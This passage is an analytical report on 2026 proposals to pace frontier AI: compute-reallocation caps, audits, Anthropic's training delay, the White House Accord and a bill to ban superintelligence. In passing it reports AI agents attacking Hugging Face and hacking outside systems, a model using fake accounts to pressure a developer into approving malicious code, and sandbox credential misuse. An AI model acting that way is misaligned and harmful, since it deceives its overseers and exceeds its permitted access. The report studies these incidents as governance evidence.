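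The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a conditional version, in which resources would move only after AI crossed a risk threshold. This would avoid slowing progress that turned out to be safe. But auditors would have to be in place before anyone crossed the threshold, and they might be late to notice that it had happened.

The AI Futures Project says the government could impose pacing today with little preparation. A commenter on its post replies that no existing statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps, so officials would have to stretch an old law or wait for Congress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains more broadly that nobody has settled what pacing means, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone develops a good one first.

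China is the other obvious difficulty. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have no new American models or methods to copy. So it thinks the United States could delay superintelligence by at most about a year on its own.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If American companies used 15% of theirs for capabilities and Chinese companies used two thirds, American companies would still be using about twice as much for that purpose. That advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

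### Moving computing power away from research

In November the project made the second option more precise. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and then shift much of it away from capabilities research. Their example, which is not data from a real company, looks like this:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
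|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Moving the computing power slows progress because researchers can test fewer ideas and run fewer AI agents to help them. The resulting models are less capable than they would have been, so they contribute less to the next round of research.

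Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt that can put a rough size on the effect:

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 15%. If its researchers do as much work as before, progress slows to (15/66)^0.45, or 51%, of its former speed. If AI does all the research and runs on the same chips, research labour falls in proportion to computing power, and progress slows to 23% of its former speed. A company that uses both people and AI would fall between these two figures.

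The limit loosens as companies buy more chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that computing power grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, in 17 months 15% of the total would be as much as 66% is now. Larsen and Dean make a similar rough estimate, that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they say is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to adopt a longer-lasting policy, either Plan A or MIRI's halt.

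The benefit also depends on how the company uses the computing power it frees. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, an early burst of safety research using customers' share cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, without postponing any new capability. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers the risk by no more than one further percentage point. If the model is right, a company could get most of the benefit of a modest slowdown by doing more safety work without slowing capabilities research. But Gan assumes that safety computing power produces knowledge that lowers later risk. The model also limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it does not test a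 ten-year delay.

### Checking where the computing power goes

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs the same kind of audit. Without one, a company could break a rule about training runs, safeguards or old models on computers that nobody was checking. Lifland wants limits on research as well as on training. Otherwise, unused methods would build up during a delay in training. This "software overhang" would carry the same risk of a sudden jump as a compute overhang, and someone could steal the methods.

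A company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used and the person or program responsible. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into research that increases capabilities and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check them.

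In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under pressure could mislabel its research or have an outside firm do it. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allowed. The system also has to separate safety work from capabilities work, which the August proposal had tried to avoid.

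In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) later compared compute caps with delays on using new models. They found caps about as good as delays or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has longer-term advantages.

### How much risk would remain

The project's published figures show roughly how much it hopes to gain, though two of the three are only examples.

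| Path | Risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% chance of AI takeover | Example in the August proposal |
| American risk ceiling, staying ahead of China | About 40% chance of AI takeover | Example in the August proposal |
| Plan A | Roughly 15% chance of catastrophe | Kokotajlo's estimate, reported by Rodriguez and Cox |

A 15% risk is still very high. To stay within it over the 12 years from 2028 to 2040, the risk from all causes combined, including escapes, secret projects and the collapse of the deal, can average only about 1.3% a year. Rodriguez and Cox also think the plan has only a 5–20% chance of happening.

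The August example converts the 40% into a ceiling of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. It allows 18 months for a takeoff at full speed, and over that time three companies at the ceiling would create a combined risk of 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). But pacing is supposed to lengthen the takeoff. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of 60%, and keeping the total to 40% would require a ceiling of just under 0.6% a month. A monthly limit alone can therefore permit more total risk the longer a slowdown lasts.

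### A timetable overtaken by forecasts

The scenario in Plan A, when the project published it, allowed until 2030 to avert superintelligence. By November, the project's forecasters expected AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. ronbodkin gives July 2027 as their median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. That date moves to February 2029 in a variant of the model where AI is slower to learn which research is valuable.

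Astral Codex Ten says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If work began in January 2027, the equipment would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. Under the July 2027 forecast, a year gained by capping research would last until July 2028, so it might not be ready in time. Under the February 2029 forecast, even the slower schedule would leave a year to spare.

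The project has already changed its advice. In August its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately, though all wanted it to begin by the time AI had fully automated software engineering. In November Lifland wrote that companies should begin pacing as soon as possible. A January cap would require companies to start within weeks, using auditing methods that Dean and Larsen consider too weak.

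Governments could act before the monitoring equipment was ready, but this would be more disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. If the shortest forecasts are right, Plan A might therefore have to begin with a much harsher stop than its authors wanted.

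## Companies pacing their own development

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest American AI companies publicly agreed that their industry should slow down. A company can pace itself without waiting for a treaty or a new law. The clearest example so far is a six-week delay at one company.

### How the companies came to ask for a slowdown

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building powerful AI is very simple, and that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going because nobody could make them stop. He preferred regulation that, in Quartz's summary, would buy time without freezing progress. He assumed that rival governments would never agree to slow down. That is about as hard to predict as whether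 alignment will succeed, and he rejects confident pessimism about alignment.

In June, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, adds that companies and countries had to be able to coordinate and verify this. Some writers took the post as a call for a pause, including Jungpil Hahn, whose article has those words in its headline, but Anthropic had asked only for the option. Scientific American reported that Anthropic would spend the following months meeting governments, researchers and rival companies to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

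In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a similar request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It left open whether anyone should use those tools. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

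On 12 September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. His reasons were the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Amodei set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, roughly like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
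3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problems of verification seriously.

Pacing in his sense means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, not that they halt training. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had taken enough time.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their leaders had rarely agreed on anything, but this was easy to agree on because a general endorsement committed nobody to a date or an amount.

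Amodei's change of mind since January also has limits. In November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they can't, which is a much higher bar than the uncertainty that persuaded him to slow down.

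### The November proposals

The November essay outlines a possible American law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the dangers of their models. Anthropic has long supported such a requirement for models on commercial release.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Safety tests and outside audits would become compulsory.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
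4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Its purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The industry as a whole would advance at a limited rate.

In Carlsmith's terms, the first three elements improve risk evaluation, and only the last two restrain capabilities. A company can therefore meet every assessment and audit requirement while developing AI as fast as it can.

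A speed limit also needs something that inspectors can measure. The most obvious candidate is the rate at which models improve, but that rate is hard to measure precisely. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate was between 1.5 and 2.8 times its earlier rate, so METR could not have told whether Anthropic was breaking a legal limit of twice the earlier rate. A rule about inputs, such as the share of computing power used for capabilities research, would be easier to check but would control the speed only indirectly.

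Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also wants a company that obeyed the law to remain liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz criticises much of Amodei's essay but strongly agrees with both points. Both also make the proposal less attractive to AI companies, which would gain from a single national rule that protected them from lawsuits.

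### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic committed to the first step in September without waiting for its competitors. In October it announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

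This improves on the investigation of the July attack, when METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. Evaluators already inside a company can notice a problem that nobody thought to ask them about. For example, an evaluator with a duty to report incidents might have made public the agents' unauthorised notes that an OpenAI team noticed in late May.

A bank examiner, though, works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Redactions can also remove what outsiders most need to see. For example, the public version of METR's report on Anthropic omits the evidence that extra training compute did not cause the company's acceleration.

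Evaluators matter to pacing because competitors will not hold back for long on each other's promises alone. The evaluators' presence does not itself slow development, but Amodei calls it the key to verifying any commitment to pace. Six evaluators can check a company's records and question its staff, though they probably cannot follow every experiment at a company where AI writes much of the code.

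### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights before it started.

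ABC News reported the delay in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei says there was no incident and no credible concern that one had occurred, although the headline could suggest that the company had found something wrong. If so, this is a rare case of a developer stopping before an accident instead of after one. The delay is also a pause in the ordinary sense, and Amodei announced it in the same essay in which he calls pausing infeasible, so he evidently objects to a general halt.

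Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it lets a new model work on its successors. This is a modest speed limit on self-improvement, and it gives staff time to find faults in the model before it can pass them on or sabotage the work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may slow the company more than either wait.

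OpenAI's main halt, a pause in training after the July attack, was not voluntary in the same way. By late August it had lasted about five weeks, nearly as long as Anthropic's planned delay. In September Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That might relieve some pressure from shareholders, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also expect a return.

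### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which now appears in White House statements as SpaceX. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

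- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

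The one-page accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
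| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that broke its public pledge might face legal consequences, but it could probably avoid them by doing the minimum.

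The accord may also change less than it appears. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, and that such controls don't always work, as the July attack showed. Anthropic and OpenAI may meet the requirement for an outside evaluator with the evaluators they already have. Seven AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that outsiders would test their models, so a promise three years later to hire an auditor is modest progress.

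None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Such a law would cover roughly the first three elements of Amodei's proposal, but not the two that would slow companies down.

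### How much delay this amounts to

In September Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a launch risk of 10% that falls by a fifth each year, a six-week delay would lower the risk to about 9.7%, a one-year delay to 8%, and a two-year delay to 6.4%.

Even this overstates the effect, because it assumes that a delay at Anthropic delays superintelligence everywhere. If Anthropic's next model would have been four weeks ahead of the nearest competitor's, a six-week delay holds the frontier back by only four weeks. If another company was going to reach the same capabilities first, the delay has no effect on the frontier. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

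Anthropic may also make up some of the lost time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to tenfold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late can get 13% to 30% more out of the same chips, as long as research on algorithms continues during the delay. The model would arrive later but be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested for a similar rule. Four generations of models would take at least 27 months under that rule, while the three waits between generations total six weeks under Anthropic's. Anthropic can also keep using the previous model during each wait, so it loses only the extra work the new model could have done.

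If every American company followed Anthropic's example, the length of the delay would still depend on China. Suppose the American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies keep their present pace. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months. The Americans have done nine months' work in that time, so the delay is nine months. If the Americans slow only to three-quarters speed, the Chinese companies catch up after three years, in which the Americans have done 27 months' work, and the delay is again nine months. Unless the followers slow down too, the leaders cannot gain more time than the length of their lead without falling behind, however they spread out the slowdown.

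Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so his extra year or two would use up all of it, and probably more. Chinese companies might slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from, and export controls on chips might hold them back further. If they don't slow down, he needs the third step, coordination with China, which he expects to be difficult.

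This weakens his case against a pause. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might overtake the democracies, but a slowdown that adds a year to development uses up as much of the lead as a one-year pause. Pacing has other advantages, though none makes it harder for China to catch up. Companies can keep improving their products and earning money, researchers get new models to study, and governments can adjust the rate as they learn more.

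### Too weak or unnecessary

Amodei's broader strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which safe companies attract staff and customers and rivals copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race can show how strong this effect would have to be. In their simplest case, with two teams that know nobody's capability, every precaution costs a team an equal amount of speed, and both choose a safety level of *s* = μ/2*e*. Now suppose that precautions attract talented people, who win back a fraction *b* of the lost speed. The formula becomes

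**s = μ / (2e(1 − b))**

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if *b* is zero, 33% if *b* is a quarter, and zero if *b* is a half. So in this model, both teams take every precaution even if recruitment offsets only half of what they lose by doing so.

The result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that recruits know which precautions each company takes. They cannot reward precautions they don't know about, and a company may be most tempted to cut the ones that nobody outside can see. The second is that a team taking every precaution is certain to build a safe AI. Mowshowitz denies that anyone knows how to do this. He thinks good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he calls the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a race to the top would bring every company up to a standard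 that was still too low.

He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for the strategy to work well, which pushes others to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The strategy reduces the danger only if Anthropic's influence on safety outweighs how much it speeds up AI development, and nobody has measured either. Larsen and Dean doubted that even their much stronger measure, a 15% cap on capabilities research, would prevent an AI takeover.

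Other critics see no need to slow down. When Anthropic published its June post, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern and expected AI to keep progressing, possibly faster. Later evidence counts against his view, because METR found faster improvement at Anthropic under every assumption it tried, though only slightly faster under some. However, faster progress in test scores does not show that runaway self-improvement will follow, and Ege Erdil still thought in late November that it was too early to pause.

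A six-week delay at one company should not trouble these critics much, because little would be lost if they are right. Their objection is stronger against the fifth element of Amodei's proposal, because a law that limited the whole industry for years would postpone useful medicines and other products. The companies could not recover that time if the danger proved imaginary.

### Self-interest

Companies that ask for rules about their own products invite suspicion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained in June that big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". On this view, warning that a product might soon design its own successors also advertises the product. Quartz similarly objected that Amodei, in his January essay, was asking the world to trust one company to "both sell the engine and mind the speed limit".

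The companies' financial interests give skeptics reason to doubt their calls for a slowdown. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence either way, since companies that sell shares have to disclose the risks they know about. But an industry-wide slowdown could help a leading company by making it harder for others to overtake it, and compulsory audits cost a small competitor a larger share of its income. In September Amodei said one advantage of coordinated pacing was that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

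Some of Anthropic's actions don't fit this explanation well. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would not delay its own next model first, and it would welcome a federal law that overrode the states and limited its liability. Six weeks is a modest sacrifice, though, and it may improve the company's reputation. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", but only the company knows how much it lost by waiting.

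A proposal can reduce risk whatever its motive, so suspicion about motives is most relevant to how far outsiders should rely on a company's word. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Self-policing depends on executives listening to such warnings even when doing so is expensive. That is a good reason to prefer evaluators who can publish without the company's permission, and to write their access into law so that no company can withdraw it.

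### Antitrust law

In the United States, the Sherman Act has forbidden competitors to make agreements that restrain trade since 1890. An agreement between AI companies to release weaker models, or to delay releases, looks a lot like a cartel's agreement to limit output. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition would lead to unsafe work.

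On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. To win, the subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and similar public statements by competitors do not necessarily prove one. The endorsements came within hours of each other, which looks suspicious, but they were all responses to the same essay. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they received less than they paid for, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in the following months.

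Antitrust law affects Amodei's three steps differently. A company may let in evaluators or postpone its own training, as long as it decides alone. The second step is legally risky because companies would be agreeing on limits with their competitors. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect a real slowdown, but companies could also use it as cover for fixing prices or shutting out newcomers.

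Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly to update safety standards, and that the chairman of the FTC, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the administration's task force. His involvement makes a federal antitrust case against those meetings less likely, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. It also offers little protection to an agreement on the pace of development, which the accord doesn't mention.

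A law that set the pace for every company would largely remove the problem, because a company obeying a legal limit isn't conspiring with its rivals to set one. The law would also bind companies other than the six signatories, such as Amazon, whose Ergo was the strongest American downloadable model in early December.

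## The bill to ban superintelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to prohibit superintelligence outright. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders compared AI development to driving towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". His announcement also cited the attack on Hugging Face (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

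### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's definition covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. A ban on systems that match human performance would also cover AGI.

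The bill would also ban some systems weaker than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

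The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Many existing models exceed this threshold, even though it is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

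Under these conditions, the pause can end once the government is ready, even if no one has made AI safer. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A department built from nothing could take much longer, and senators could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm its leaders. The ban on precursor traits would remain after the pause, so companies might still be unable to resume work on their most capable models.

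### Its prospects in Congress

The bill has not become law. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Voters elected a new Congress in November, but the current one sits until 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

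The bill would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His term runs until January 2029, well after some forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive.

The bill has some support inside the AI industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

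### Public support for delay

Demand for a ban grew after the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" on safety. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. By the end of 2025 the statement had more than 100,000 signatures. Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later cited it in a separate bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

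The Sanders-Casar bill is stricter than the statement because its ban on superintelligence is permanent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and supports an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The ban is permanent in the sense that the bill sets no test for lifting it. A later Congress could still repeal it, but would have to decide for itself what evidence was sufficient.

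Polls find strong support for caution, but they do not show that most people want this bill:

- The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.
- Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025. They found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.
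- In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe and people who would never accept it. Only the second group clearly wants a permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition. Respondents did not have to weigh the medicines or income they might give up. Gallup asked about a slower pace, and the environmental poll did not measure fear of superintelligence.

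Concern about the environment could still help the bill. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon have found common ground in opposing data centres. But a voter who objects to a data centre's use of water or power might be satisfied if the company moved it, which would not delay superintelligence.

### Defining something that does not exist

Legislators have banned technologies before anyone built them. In 2001 Britain banned human reproductive cloning by making it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Every cloner would have to take that physical step, so Parliament did not have to define a clone or predict what one would be like. Building superintelligence involves no equally obvious step to ban. Training a large model comes closest, but people train large models for many other purposes.

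A definition based on human performance leaves open which humans and which tasks count. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 60 of 100 tasks but beats the best specialist on only ten. It exceeds human performance on most tasks if the standard is the average adult, but not if it is the best specialist. Legislators could adopt the Forecasting Research Institute's approach to AGI, which specifies a percentile of professionals and a share of tasks. They would then need tests for those tasks, and developers might train models to score just below the threshold.

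A definition based on the power to destroy humanity describes the danger better, but no one can safely test whether a system has that power. MIRI's draft treaty, which has a similar definition, relies on compute limits instead. The Sanders-Casar bill relies on compute and on precursor traits, which inspectors could observe before a system became superintelligent, but many existing systems have those traits.

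Critics say the bill would therefore criminalise current AI. The table gives evidence on whether it would apply to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, using results from earlier models where necessary.

| Listed trait | Evidence | Does the model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 | Very probably |
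| Getting around restrictions to hack computers | Mythos 5.2 rediscovered most of the known software flaws in a test and sometimes used credentials from outside a sandbox | Very probably |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons | Unclear, and it may depend on whether safeguards count |
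| Deceiving humans | Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code | Yes, on a broad reading |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can write new tools and instructions for themselves but do not normally change their own weights | Depends on the meaning of "functions" |

The charge is correct if the bill is read literally. A model needs only one of the traits to be banned, and "deceiving humans" could cover models as old as GPT-4, which tricked a human worker in a 2023 test. Because the ban includes possession, it could also apply to anyone who had downloaded a capable open model. In this respect the bill is harsher than MIRI's treaty, which would let people keep using existing models.

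A company might reply that a trait counts only if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and that ordinary deception could not. But nobody knows which traits could. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that depended on whether a crime posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges would have less experience to draw on with superintelligence than they had with injuries, because nobody has seen a superintelligence.

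The sponsors do not deny that the bill would apply to current models. When they introduced it, their stated reason for acting was that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar also says that the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry sets rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The point about other industries is a good argument for outside regulation, but not for applying the same prohibition to a chatbot that can lie and a system that can design its successor.

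The penalties also apply to reckless violations, as Reason points out, which makes the bill's wording more important. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. One reason to include it is that developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do. If prosecutors had to prove intent, a company could train a dangerous model and truthfully say that it had not meant to. But a researcher facing prison needs to know which risks are forbidden, and wording that covers a trait almost every new model might have gives little guidance.

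The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley, offers one way to narrow the definition. It sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶ operations and would create a testing programme to inform later regulation. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Legislators could combine the two approaches by banning a trait only above a specified test score and having a regulator propose updates. This would make the law much clearer, though Congress might approve updates too slowly to keep up with AI.

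### Banning only recursive self-improvement

In November, the day after METR published its report on Anthropic's faster progress, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later called a "skinny bill" against it a priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term only once and does not define it.

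The ban's effect depends on how much of the research AI may do. A ban on only fully autonomous self-improvement would forbid nothing that exists, and might take effect only when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would apply to ordinary programming tools. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reports that leading companies disclosed in September that AI is increasingly building its next version. Any line between these two extremes would therefore fall somewhere in a process that is already under way.

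Congress could instead adopt one of the AI Futures Project's pacing rules, such as a cap on research compute or a delay before a new model works on its successor. Companies could then continue to sell AI for other work. Such a rule could delay superintelligence without banning it, because human researchers could still build it more slowly. Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on self-improvement, so he might support this narrower bill, although he does not support the September bill.

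### What governments and courts can already do

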